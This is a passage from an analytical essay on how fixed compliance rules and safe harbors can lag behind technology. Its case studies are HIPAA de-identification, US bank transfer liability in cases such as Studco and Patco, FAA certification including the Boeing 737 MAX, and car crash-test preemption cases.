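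Experts can also miss new attacks. Hospitals sometimes share hashed tokens, which are scrambled codes computed from details such as a patient's name and birth date, so that researchers can link one person's records without seeing the name. The safe harbor method generally forbids codes derived from a patient's information, but an expert may approve them. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (2025) found that when such tokens were shared with basic demographic data, an attacker could identify fewer than 1 percent of people in most populations under 5 million, but more than 10 to 20 percent at national scale.

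Sweeney and colleagues note that university ethics boards sometimes consider the list as a benchmark for studies that HIPAA does not cover, where it gives no legal protection, so convenience and familiarity must also help keep it in use. Under HIPAA, though, the safe harbor removes the main reason to look beyond the list, and the expert route does not restore that reason.

Because technology changes, some experts put an expiry date on their certificates and reassess any new release after that date. The list has no expiry date, but HHS could add one, or require a re-identification test before a hospital releases free text. The test would work only if a hospital that found a problem could fix the data and keep its legal protection, because under the present rule a hospital is safer if it doesn't test.

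## Bank transfers matched by account number alone

Under the HIPAA list, a hospital can lose its protection by testing its own data and finding a problem. American banks have a similar reason not to check whether the payee's name on a business payment matches the account number. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that states enact with small variations, lets the receiving bank rely on the account number alone as long as it does not know that the name conflicts with it. The rule suited the 1980s, when comparing names meant paying a clerk to read each payment. Software can now compare them, and banks in Britain and the European Union check the name before sending the money.

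### The rule and the drafters' reason

Article 4A of the UCC dates from 1989 and covers electronic transfers by businesses, while a separate federal statute covers consumers. At the time, business transfers exceeded a trillion dollars a day and no comprehensive body of law governed them, according to *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Wollman, 2014).

Section 4A-207 (reproduced with its official comment in the D.C. Code's *Misdescription of beneficiary*) covers payments that name one person but give another person's account number. A receiving bank that does not know of the conflict may rely on the number and "need not determine whether the name and number refer to the same person".

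The drafters explained in the comment that machines already processed most payments by account number alone, even if a payment included the payee's name. They reasoned that requiring banks to compare the two would force a return to manual handling, which was expensive and prone to error. Yet the protection also covers banks that process payments by hand. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Misdescription of Beneficiary* goes further and protects any transfer that the receiving bank processes fully automatically.

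The drafters illustrated the rule with a thief who impersonates an investor named Doe. The thief tells a mutual fund to sell Doe's shares and wire the money to "Doe's account", but supplies the account number of Roe, a gem merchant. Roe believes the thief has paid for some gems and gives them to him. Roe acted in good faith and can keep the money, so someone else must bear the loss.

| What the banks and the fund knew | Who bears the loss |
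|---|---|
| Roe's bank did not know of the mismatch, and the fund had notice that banks may pay by number alone | The mutual fund |
| Roe's bank did not know of the mismatch, and the fund had no such notice | The fund's own bank |
| Roe's bank knew of the mismatch and paid anyway | Roe's bank |

The fund's bank can give notice once, in a signed statement that covers all later payments, so a careful bank will rarely bear the loss. The drafters thought it fair to leave the loss with the fund because it had dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number, but only Roe's bank could see whose account it was.

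Clements (2019), in the Banking Law Journal, calls the provision a "safe harbor" for banks that automate their transfers. The provision comes close to deemed compliance, because a bank keeps its protection even if someone proves it could easily have checked the name.

### Studco v. 1st Advantage

In 2018 scammers posing as the Ohio supplier Olympic Steel e-mailed one of its customers, the New York metal fabricator Studco Building Systems, to say that Olympic had changed banks. The messages came from "Olysteel.net" rather than the real domain, "Olysteel.com", and were full of grammatical errors, according to McCullagh, in *Fourth Circuit*. Studco did not verify the change and sent four payments, worth more than $558,000, to an account at 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union in Virginia. The payments went through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that banks use to exchange electronic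 payments.

Each payment was made out to Olympic Steel, but the account belonged to a credit union member whom the scammers had also deceived. She had answered a job advertisement and believed she was handling money for real estate deals. The scammers got the money, and the FBI never identified them.

The credit union's software had detected the mismatch. According to GASA's *US Appeals Court Ruling*, the report on each deposit warned that the payee's name did not contain the account holder's last name. Nobody read the reports. The system generated hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day and did not notify anyone of them (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025, *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*).

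Studco sued in 2019. In January 2023 Judge Raymond Jackson held the credit union liable, according to CU Times' *Appeals Court Rules 1st Advantage FCU Not Liable for Fraudulent ACH Transfers* (2025). He accepted that the law required actual knowledge, but found that the credit union would have known if it had exercised due diligence. He relied on the UCC's rules about when an organization knows something, which require reasonable routines for passing significant information to the person handling a transaction. In his view the credit union had no such routines.

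The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in March 2025. It held that a bank knows of a mismatch only if an employee is actually aware of it when the bank accepts the deposit. The rules on routines cover information that one employee has and fails to pass on, not information that no employee has. No employee had read the warnings, so the credit union did not know of the mismatch. The judges also noted that the ACH network handles more than 33 billion transfers a year, and reasoned that the loss should fall on whoever dealt with the scammers.

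Judge James Wynn agreed with this test but thought the credit union might have failed it. Before the last two payments, the account holder's attempts to wire money overseas had triggered a federal sanctions alert, and a compliance manager had investigated the account. Wynn thought a court could infer that the manager had noticed the mismatch. He still voted for the credit union because he read the statute as letting Studco seek its money only from its own bank.

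The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 6, 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025). By then, a Massachusetts court had cited the Fourth Circuit's decision in dismissing a similar claim against Truist Bank.

### A reason not to read the warnings

The test gives banks an incentive to leave mismatch warnings unread, which the drafters probably did not intend. Law360's *Breaking Down 4th Circ. Actual Knowledge Ruling For Banks* advises that a bank has no duty to investigate a mismatch, but that investigating may create the knowledge that makes it liable. The law firm Katten titled its summary of the case *The More You Know Can Hurt You*.

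The credit union had a reasonable answer to the charge of carelessness. In their *Brief in Opposition* (2025), its lawyers, Bredehoft and Pratt, told the Supreme Court that almost all name mismatches are immaterial and that the software would flag a payment to "John X" if the account was under "X, John". A small institution could not investigate thousands of these by hand. They also wrote that each warning appeared only after the credit union had accepted the deposit. If so, reading the first warning could not have stopped the first payment, but it might have stopped the other three.

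The argument is strong against manual review but weaker against better software, which could ignore word order and flag only serious mismatches, such as a personal account receiving large payments meant for a steel company. A bank gains no legal protection under section 4A-207 by installing such software.

According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Amici Tell Fourth Circuit That District Court Ruling Imperils Funds Transfer Laws* (2023), payment industry trade groups argued that receiving banks still have duties under anti-money-laundering laws, but owe them to the government and not to the person who sent the payment. A regulator might therefore penalize a bank for ignoring its warnings, but the defrauded customer would get nothing.

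Even an apparently open test, such as due diligence, can end up requiring no more than the statute already permits. In a 2019 case against Wells Fargo, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit considered whether the bank had used due diligence when its system ignored names. The judges "easily" concluded that it had, because the statute expressly allowed the system to work that way.

### Checking the name before paying

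In 2020, Britain launched a service called Confirmation of Payee. A payer enters the payee's name along with the account number, and the service compares that name with the one on the receiving account before the payment goes out. If the names differ, the payer decides whether to continue. This deals with the credit union's problem of trivial mismatches, because a payer usually knows whether "John X" and "X, John" are the same person. Such a check would probably have shown Studco that the account did not belong to Olympic Steel.

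The British regulator extended the service to more than 99 percent of transfers on Faster Payments, the country's near-instant payment network. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, more than 320 organizations now offer the check and complete over 2 million checks a day.

The name check's effect on fraud is harder to measure than its use. Vixio, a news service on payments regulation, reported that the regulator found fewer misdirected payments and thought the checks had prevented an even larger rise in scams. Victims of scams that trick people into authorizing a payment still lost £355 million in the first half of 2021, according to Credit Connect's *PSR sets out plans for fraud prevention tool* (2021), and £460 million in the whole of 2023. A scammer on the phone can tell a victim to ignore the warning, and the check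 doesn't help when the victim trusts the named person.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers who fall for these scams, with the receiving bank paying half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that monthly losses on Faster Payments in the first year were about 21 percent below their 2023 average, a drop worth £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation could not isolate its effect, but losses fell most at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. The refund covers consumers, charities and very small businesses up to £85,000 per claim, so it would not have fully compensated Studco.

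Banks in the euro area have had to offer free name checks on euro transfers since October 9, 2025. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results: match, close match, no match and verification not possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name on the account. NoCash's *EPC's Verification of Payee scheme* (2025) reports that 2,785 payment firms had joined the scheme by early November 2025. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, had processed 57.4 million requests through its own service by the end of February 2026.

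These figures measure use and are little evidence about fraud. They do show that the system can run at scale, and *Verification of Payee*, from the French bank Natixis, reports that the warnings had a roughly neutral effect on the number of transfers in the first weeks. The most impressive result is a claim by the technology vendor Tietoevry Banking, in FinTech Global's *EU instant payment rules*, that name checks in the Netherlands helped cut fraud by 81 percent and misdirected payments by 67 percent. Britain's experience is a reason to doubt the fraud figure. The figure for misdirected payments is more plausible, since a payer who has mistyped a number has good reason to heed the warning.

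American law has not followed. The District of Columbia amended section 4A-207 in 2024 but kept the permission to ignore names. American banks may check names, as the software at 1st Advantage did, but the British kind of check works only if the receiving bank answers the payer's bank. No bank can build that alone, so the difference between the countries is partly a coordination problem, which regulators in Britain and Europe solved by mandating the check. Section 4A-207 does more to explain why a bank would leave its own software's warnings unread than why American banks lack the British kind of check.

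### The open standard for stolen passwords

In Studco's case, the customer ordered the payments itself. Article 4A applies a different rule when a thief breaks into a customer's online account and orders them. The customer's bank then normally bears the loss, but Section 4A-202 lets it shift the loss to the customer if the two agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith.

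A judge decides whether a security procedure is reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use. The procedure need not be the best available. The law also treats a procedure as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by the resulting payments. Even if the procedure is reasonable, the bank bears the loss under section 4A-203 if the customer proves that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff, systems or information.

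Because general use is one of the factors, the standard can rise as banks improve their security. Courts have also looked to guidance from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of federal banking agencies. In October 2005 the FFIEC warned banks that a password alone was not enough for high-risk transactions. It recommended combining different kinds of proof, such as something the user knows and something the user has, or adding other layers of security. It also told banks to adjust their security as technology and threats changed.

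### Patco: too many security questions

Ocean Bank in Maine bought a new security system to comply with the 2005 guidance and had it running by January 2007. The system gave each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000, based on details such as the computer, its location and the customer's usual payments. A score above 750 or a payment above a dollar threshold triggered personal security questions that the customer had answered in advance. The bank set the threshold at $100,000 in August 2007 and cut it to $1 in June 2008.

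The lower threshold weakened the system, even though it looked stricter. Lynch (2012) explains why in *Patco Construction Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*. Patco, a building contractor that banked there, had never made an online payroll payment larger than $36,634.74. Under the old threshold, it would have seen the questions only when something looked unusual. Now its staff typed the answers for every transfer, at least once a week. Criminals were already using keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types, which could now capture the password and the answers together.

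In May 2009 thieves used a Patco employee's password to order six payments totaling $588,851.26. They used an unfamiliar computer and sent money to people Patco had never paid. Patco's usual risk scores ranged from 10 to 214, and the fraudulent payments scored as high as 790. The system responded to the high scores by asking the same questions it asked on every transfer, and the thieves knew the answers. Nobody at the bank read the risk reports. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, but Patco still lost $345,444.43.

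If the threshold had stayed at $100,000, the first stolen payment, for $56,594, would still have triggered the questions because its risk score was 790. But the thieves might not have had the answers. Investigators found traces of password-stealing malware on Patco's computers, but a scan had deleted the key needed to confirm what the malware had recorded.

A federal trial judge held in 2011 that Ocean Bank's security was commercially reasonable, but the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit disagreed in 2012. The system's supplier had warned as early as 2005 against relying on frequent security questions. By 2009 many banks used tokens, small devices that generate a new password each time, and New England community banks without tokens commonly had staff review suspicious payments. The court stressed that the bank's failures made its security unreasonable when taken together, not individually.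 According to Proskauer's *Door to Increased Liability for Banks Opened by U.S. Court of Appeals*, this was the first federal appeals decision to reject a bank's defense that its procedures were reasonable. The bank had bought its system to satisfy the 2005 guidance, but that did not protect it from being judged by the practices of 2009.

### Choice Escrow: a safeguard the customer refused

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for real estate buyers, lost $440,000 in March 2010. A thief used a virus to get an employee's password and imitate the employee's computer, which got past the software BancorpSouth Bank used to recognize its customers' computers.

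BancorpSouth had also offered dual control, which requires a second employee to log in separately and approve each payment. Choice declined it and signed a waiver. In November 2009 a Choice manager asked the bank about a wire fraud scheme, and the bank recommended dual control again. The manager refused because one employee was often alone in the office.

Choice's lawyers argued that the bank fell short of the 2005 guidance because it relied on passwords both with and without dual control, according to Krebs on Security (2014). The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument, though it acknowledged, in a passage that IBM quotes, that "cyber crime evolves rapidly" and that guidance from 2005 could become outdated. The court held that dual control was itself a reasonable safeguard, since a virus on one employee's computer would not have been enough to send the money. Choice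 bore the loss because it had refused dual control in writing.

Choice also argued that reasonable security required a person to review every payment. The court said Article 4A did not impose such a rigid standard. The First Circuit had not required such a review either. It faulted Ocean Bank for weakening its automatic defense and putting nothing in its place, even though the bank's software was flagging the thefts. Unlike Choice, Patco had not clearly turned down any security measure, and it disputed that the bank had ever told it about optional e-mail alerts.

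### Which rule kept up

Ocean Bank and 1st Advantage both had software that flagged the fraudulent payments, and nobody at either institution read the results. That failure helped Patco win its appeal against Ocean Bank, but it protected 1st Advantage from liability. The open standard in Patco's case let judges consider tokens, keyloggers and what neighboring banks were doing. The fixed permission to match transfers by account number alone gave judges in the credit union's case no reason to consider whether comparing names had become inexpensive.

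The contrast may exaggerate the effect of the legal rule. Section 4A-202 concerns a bank's own customers, whom it wants to keep, while section 4A-207 protects it against strangers. Ocean Bank first upgraded its security in response to regulators' guidance, before anyone had sued. Banks might have improved their password systems almost as quickly under a weaker standard.

The open standard also gives banks less certainty about how courts will rule on the security systems they choose. A magistrate judge and a trial judge approved Ocean Bank's security before three appeals judges rejected it, and the appeals court left open what responsibilities Patco had. 1st Advantage still went through six years of litigation under the fixed rule, but courts can now dismiss later cases early, such as the one against Truist.

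Under section 4A-202, a bank can be nearly certain of its legal protection if it offers a customer a safeguard that is reasonable by current practice and gets any refusal in writing. A revised section 4A-207 could protect a receiving bank on similar terms if the bank answered name queries or returned payments with serious mismatches. The bank would then be safer reading mismatch warnings than ignoring them.

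## Small aircraft and the Boeing 737

An aircraft manufacturer cannot sell a finished airplane for ordinary use until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, and the cheapest way to win approval is usually to repeat what the FAA has accepted before. This system, which some proposals for regulating AI take as a model, has helped make airline travel very safe. It also kept inexpensive safety equipment out of many small airplanes for years, and it let Boeing put an older style of warning system into a 737 model certified in 2017.

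### How an accepted method becomes the cheapest one

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply, then shows by test, analysis or inspection that the design meets each one. Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations covers small airplanes, and Part 25 covers airliners. A certificate does not stop crash victims from suing the manufacturer.

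For many rules, the FAA publishes a method of showing compliance that it will accept. The method works as a safe harbor with the FAA, since a manufacturer that follows it has met the rule. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) describes accepted methods as "one means, but not the only means" of compliance. A manufacturer may propose its own method but has to persuade the FAA to accept it. A novel design may also need an exemption, special conditions written for that airplane, or a finding that it is as safe as the rule intended.

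Suppose the accepted test for a warning device costs $200,000. A newer, more accurate test costs $120,000, but the manufacturer must spend another $60,000 arguing for it. If the FAA refuses, which has a one-in-three chance of happening, the manufacturer must run the accepted test as well. The expected cost of trying the newer test is $120,000 + $60,000 + (1/3 × $200,000), or about $247,000, so the manufacturer will choose the older test even though the newer one is better and cheaper to run. Once the FAA had accepted the newer test, rivals could use it without having to argue for it, so each company would prefer that another go first.

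In 2011 the FAA set up a committee of companies, trade associations and foreign regulators to review Part 23. The committee reported a prevailing view in the industry that the only way to reduce the business risk of certifying a new airplane was to avoid novel designs and test methods. It called prescriptive requirements a major barrier to safety improvements in new and existing airplanes.

Part 23 had also become too strict for simple airplanes. It categorized airplanes by weight and engine type, which had once been a good guide to their complexity. When manufacturers began building light, high-performance airplanes, the FAA added tougher rules for them, some borrowed from the airliner standards. Simple airplanes of similar weight then had to meet some of those rules too.

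### Angle-of-attack indicators

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Pilots of small airplanes usually judge this danger by airspeed, but the stalling speed rises with weight and in steep turns. An angle-of-attack indicator shows directly how close the wing is to stalling. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *FAA streamlines AOA approval*, a joint government and industry committee identified these indicators as the most effective system available for reducing loss-of-control accidents.

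Amateur-built aircraft do not need a type certificate. The FAA issues them experimental certificates if amateurs did most of the building. Their owners had installed low-cost angle-of-attack indicators for many years, while the owner of a factory-built Cessna needed approval for similar equipment. In a 2014 announcement carried by AVweb, the FAA acknowledged that the effort and cost of approval had limited the use of these indicators in private flying.

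This is good evidence that approval costs kept the devices out of certified aircraft, since the technology was available to both groups at the same time. But the groups also differ in other ways. People who build their own airplanes tend to like new gadgets, and they install equipment without paying a mechanic. Amateur-built aircraft also have more accidents than factory-built ones, so they are not a model of safety despite their freedom to adopt new equipment.

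Amateur builders could also buy inexpensive digital autopilots well before owners of certified airplanes could. From about 2017, the FAA approved several of them for common Cessnas and Pipers.

On February 5, 2014, the FAA began letting manufacturers build angle-of-attack indicators to a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body, and certify by letter that they had done so. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *FAA Releases Relaxed AoA Policy for GA Aircraft* (2014) explains that owners could install such a device as a minor modification. The FAA (2014) limited the policy to indicators that supplement the required instruments. The policy memo would expire in three years unless the agency extended it or wrote it into an order, whereas the HIPAA list of identifiers has no expiry date.

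In 2016 the FAA extended the idea to other "non-required safety enhancing equipment". Flying's *New FAA Policy Encourages the Use of Safety Equipment* lists traffic and terrain warnings, attitude indicators and fire extinguishing systems among the devices the policy covered. A device qualified only if its failure would have no more than minor effects. Owners could therefore add a modern instrument more easily than they could replace a required old one.

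The policies put more equipment into airplanes. An FAA notice encouraging pilots to use the indicators said that Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, had fitted them to all its Cessna trainers. Whether they affected accidents is much less certain. The FAA's own memo said only that an indicator "may aid" in preventing loss of control, and flight schools that buy indicators probably also train their pilots better than average.

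### Electronic displays and fatal accidents

New equipment does not always make flying safer. In the early 2000s, manufacturers began replacing the round dials in light airplanes with electronic displays, known as glass cockpits. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, studied more than 8,000 small piston airplanes built between 2002 and 2006, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Study Shows That Introducing "Glass Cockpits" in General Aviation Doesn't Lead*.

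The airplanes with electronic displays had fewer accidents overall but more fatal ones. Trescott, in *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, gives the rates as 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours with electronic displays and 0.43 with conventional dials. Trescott notes that both were below the 2007 rate of 1.18 for private flying as a whole.

Pilots with electronic displays flew differently from those without them. AVweb's *NTSB: No Evidence Glass Cockpits Improve Safety* reports that accidents in airplanes with the displays more often involved a single pilot who was older, more experienced and qualified to fly on instruments, and more often involved terrain or bad weather. Long trips through cloud are riskier than short local flights in either kind of airplane. The displays may also have encouraged pilots to attempt harder trips, in which case the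 equipment would be partly responsible for the extra deaths.

The NTSB blamed the complexity of the displays and their variation from one airplane to another. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2010) to the FAA made six proposals, including better training on specific equipment. A later AOPA study of 20,000 airplanes delivered between 1996 and 2010 found that advanced cockpits had not reduced accident rates, and that airplanes with electronic displays had more accidents during takeoffs, landings and go-arounds (Flying, *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says*).

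These studies weaken the case against the old Part 23 in two ways. First, manufacturers sold thousands of airplanes with electronic displays while the prescriptive rules were still in force, so the rules did not keep all modern equipment out of new airplanes. The barrier was higher for inexpensive devices and older airplanes, where approval was expensive relative to the equipment. Second, the studies show that slow approval can help pilots who move between airplanes, because the instruments all work the same way.

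### Rewriting the rules for small airplanes

The rewrite of Part 23 took nine years from the first study in 2008. Congress ordered it in the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, and the new rules took effect on August 30, 2017. They cover airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a takeoff weight of up to 19,000 pounds, and they replace most prescriptive requirements with outcome-based ones. For example, the old rule required a stall warning to begin at least 5 knots above the stalling speed, while the new one requires a clear and distinctive warning with enough margin to prevent an accidental stall.

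Detailed methods moved into private standards that the FAA reviews and accepts. The first list, in the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), contained 63 methods drawn from 30 ASTM standards. The FAA accepted 46 of them as published and changed the other 17. Each acceptance is tied to a dated edition, but the FAA can update it by publishing a notice instead of rewriting the regulation. It accepted material from the 2021 edition of the main standard in March 2022 and from the 2024 edition in May 2025, according to its notices from those years. The delay was roughly a year, compared with nine years for the rewrite.

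A manufacturer may still show compliance by following the previous version of Part 23, so older methods remain protected. According to the 2022 notice, the accepted methods were for traditional airplanes, not novel designs, so a company with an unusual aircraft must still negotiate its own methods.

The FAA predicted that the rewrite would bring $27.8 million in benefits and $3.9 million in costs, in 2015 dollars. Only $9.9 million of the benefits came from lower certification costs. The other $17.9 million came from improved safety, which the FAA linked to new requirements on stalls and icing. The certification saving is small for something the industry had called a major barrier, although this kind of forecast cannot include airplanes that nobody tried to design.

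In July 2025 the FAA also widened the light-sport category, in which manufacturers don't need a type certificate and instead declare that their aircraft meet accepted standards. The rule replaced the old weight limit with limits based mainly on stalling speed, which opened the category to heavier airplanes and to some with four seats. Manufacturers have been able to use the new certification rules only since July 2026, which is too recent for accident figures to show an effect.

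### Keeping an old certificate

Airliner manufacturers can avoid much of the cost of a new type certificate by amending an old one. Each amendment allows some grandfathering, which lets existing products follow the rules in force when they were first approved. In 1997 the FAA warned that a series of small changes could add up to a very different airplane that had never had to meet newer standards.

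The FAA responded in 2000 with the changed product rule, 14 CFR § 21.101. An applicant making a significant change must meet the rules in force on the date of its application. The main exceptions allow older rules for parts of the airplane that the change does not affect, and where meeting the newer rule would not materially improve safety or would be impractical. In 2012 the FAA narrowed the wording from the whole "changed product" to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that this made the text match existing practice.

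The Boeing 737 was first certified in 1967. Boeing had been considering an entirely new replacement, but in 2011 American Airlines was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus, which was offering its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. The resulting 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737.

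Boeing's application listed 201 significant changes from the previous model. The FAA ruled in July 2012 that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so the newest rules would apply unless Boeing qualified for an exception. The final approval had exceptions for about 40 regulations, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule.

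### The exception for cockpit warnings

A newer regulation, § 25.1322, requires urgent cockpit warnings to reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Alerting systems must also be designed to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Most airliners certified since 1982 have a central screen that names each fault and helps the crew decide which to handle first. The 737 had warning lights at the top of the instrument panel, and pilots had to look for the details among the switches and lights overhead.

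In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that the existing 737 alerts would not comply and proposed to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain. Boeing also told the FAA that it wanted to keep the cockpit similar to those of earlier 737s. An airline with hundreds of 737s saves money when the same pilots can fly all of them with little extra training. Boeing was promising customers that pilots of the previous model could move to the MAX without simulator training.

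The FAA accepted the argument. In 2022 MITRE, a nonprofit research organization the FAA had commissioned to study the process, called the exception "inherently flawed". According to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022), Boeing had put the cost of compliance above $10 billion. MITRE observed that this could pay for developing a new airplane, and that the FAA had no effective way to evaluate the figure. Boeing had also argued that it fixed the specific problem after each of three earlier fatal 737 accidents in which the alerts were a factor. MITRE thought this showed the weakness of repairing an old system after each crash.

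### What caused the two crashes

Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings because the 737 is low to the ground. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up toward a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor led the MCAS software to force the airplane into repeated dives, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes*. The FAA (2022) identified three main safety problems with MCAS: its use of one sensor, its repeated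 commands, and how far it could move the stabilizer.

| Factor | Main source |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor and repeated its commands | Boeing's new software |
| Certification did not examine how the old sensors would interact with MCAS | The changed product rule, which focuses on changes and the areas they affect |
| Several simultaneous alerts confused the pilots | The sensor failure, probably made worse by the exception |
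| Pilots did not know about MCAS | Boeing's decision, with an incentive from the exception |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds | Outdated guidance that also applied to new designs |

Grandfathering did not exempt MCAS itself from modern rules, since the software was new. The review panel found that Boeing never assessed it against § 25.1302, a newer rule on equipment that pilots use. Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns. Later extending it to low speeds made it much more aggressive, but Boeing did not consistently update the safety analyses. FAA staff received information about MCAS in fragments. The panel believed that the staff would probably have required a special review if they had understood the details.

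The four-second assumption shows how an accepted method can stay in use after its justification no longer holds. FAA guidance for test pilots often allowed one second to notice a malfunction and three more to react. The panel traced the three seconds back to guidance from 1968, when crews constantly watched the autopilot, and found no studies to support the figures. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabilizer by a little over 1 degree (4 × 0.27), which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. One Boeing test pilot took 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

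A new type certificate would not have removed this assumption. It would not have modernized the method of safety analysis either, because the FAA still used 1988 guidance that the panel called "geriatric" and that an advisory group had proposed replacing in 2001.

The exception for cockpit warnings is the strongest link between grandfathering and the crashes. MITRE argued that a modern warning system would have required simulator training anyway, which would have left Boeing with little reason to hide MCAS. Engineers or pilots might then have noticed that MCAS depended on one sensor. This argument is plausible, but several things would have had to go differently, and Boeing could have designed MCAS to use two sensors under the existing rules.

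Experts disagree about whether a new certificate would have made the MAX safer. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked a wide range of people in aviation, and all of the experts said it would not have. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because the old certificate had allowed Boeing to leave out modern safety features. MITRE found no evidence that jets certified as derivatives had been less safe overall, and estimated that full certification would cost about $750 million more for each one. Airbus also certified its re-engined A320 as a derivative. The crashes are therefore better evidence against particular exceptions than against derivative certificates in general.

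### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying any airliner whose warning system fell short of the current rule, starting two years later. Lawmakers expected Boeing to finish certifying the MAX family by then, but the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were late. Boeing objected that a different cockpit in the MAX 10 would create new risks for pilots who moved between versions.

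Congress waived the deadline in December 2022. In return, it required every MAX to have a third measure of the angle of attack, which a computer calculates from other data, and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reported that Boeing would have three years to retrofit the existing airplanes.

Retrofitting the whole fleet addresses Boeing's objection about mixed cockpits better than an exemption does, since pilots will find the same improvements in every MAX. The retrofit works much like England's order to remove fax machines, but the improvements still fall short of the full rule. The first restrictions begin a year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, according to the agency's December 2025 notice. The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026. The MAX 10 completed its last planned certification flight in July, after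 976 test flights, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026).

The FAA has been slower to revise the changed product rule. The review panel recommended in 2019 that the FAA examine each change for its effect on the whole airplane, including the crew, and define when an old design can no longer support modern safety features. Congress asked about a simpler remedy, a time limit on derivative certificates, but Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds* reports that MITRE found it would bring "no clear safety benefit". An advisory committee proposed criteria for when a changed airplane needs a new certificate in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024). In July 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, the committee was still sending recommendations to the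 FAA.

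## Car crash tests, where passing gives no immunity

American carmakers, unlike aircraft manufacturers, certify their own products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards, each manufacturer declares that its cars meet them, and the agency later buys some of the cars to check. The rule on bank transfers combined a fixed practice with protection from lawsuits. Crash testing also uses a fixed test, but a manufacturer whose car passes every federal test can still lose a lawsuit over the car's design. Even without that protection, the test fell behind the available technology.

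### What passing is worth in court

Under 49 U.S.C. § 30103(e), meeting a federal motor vehicle standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Compliance is therefore only evidence, as it is under ordinary negligence law. Some states give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its design met a mandatory federal standard, but an injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate.

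The same statute forbids states to set a safety standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court had to decide how these provisions fit together. Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving the airbag out. Her lawyers, from Trial Lawyers for Public Justice, relied on the provision about common-law liability. The Justice Department's brief, *Geier v. American Honda*, supported Honda.

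Honda won by five votes to four. The federal standard required automatic protection in only a tenth of each company's 1987 cars and let companies choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts. Regulators wanted a gradual start and a mix of devices, partly because they feared a public backlash against airbags. The majority held that a verdict requiring an airbag in every car would have defeated that plan.

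*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) kept the exception narrow. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan, in an aisle seat that had only a lap belt. Federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for such seats. Mazda argued that *Geier* therefore protected it, but the Court unanimously let the family sue. Regulators had allowed the choice because they thought shoulder belts in those seats would cost too much for the benefit, not because they wanted to preserve a mix of belts. The Court reasoned that if such a judgment could block a lawsuit, almost every federal safety standard would become a maximum.

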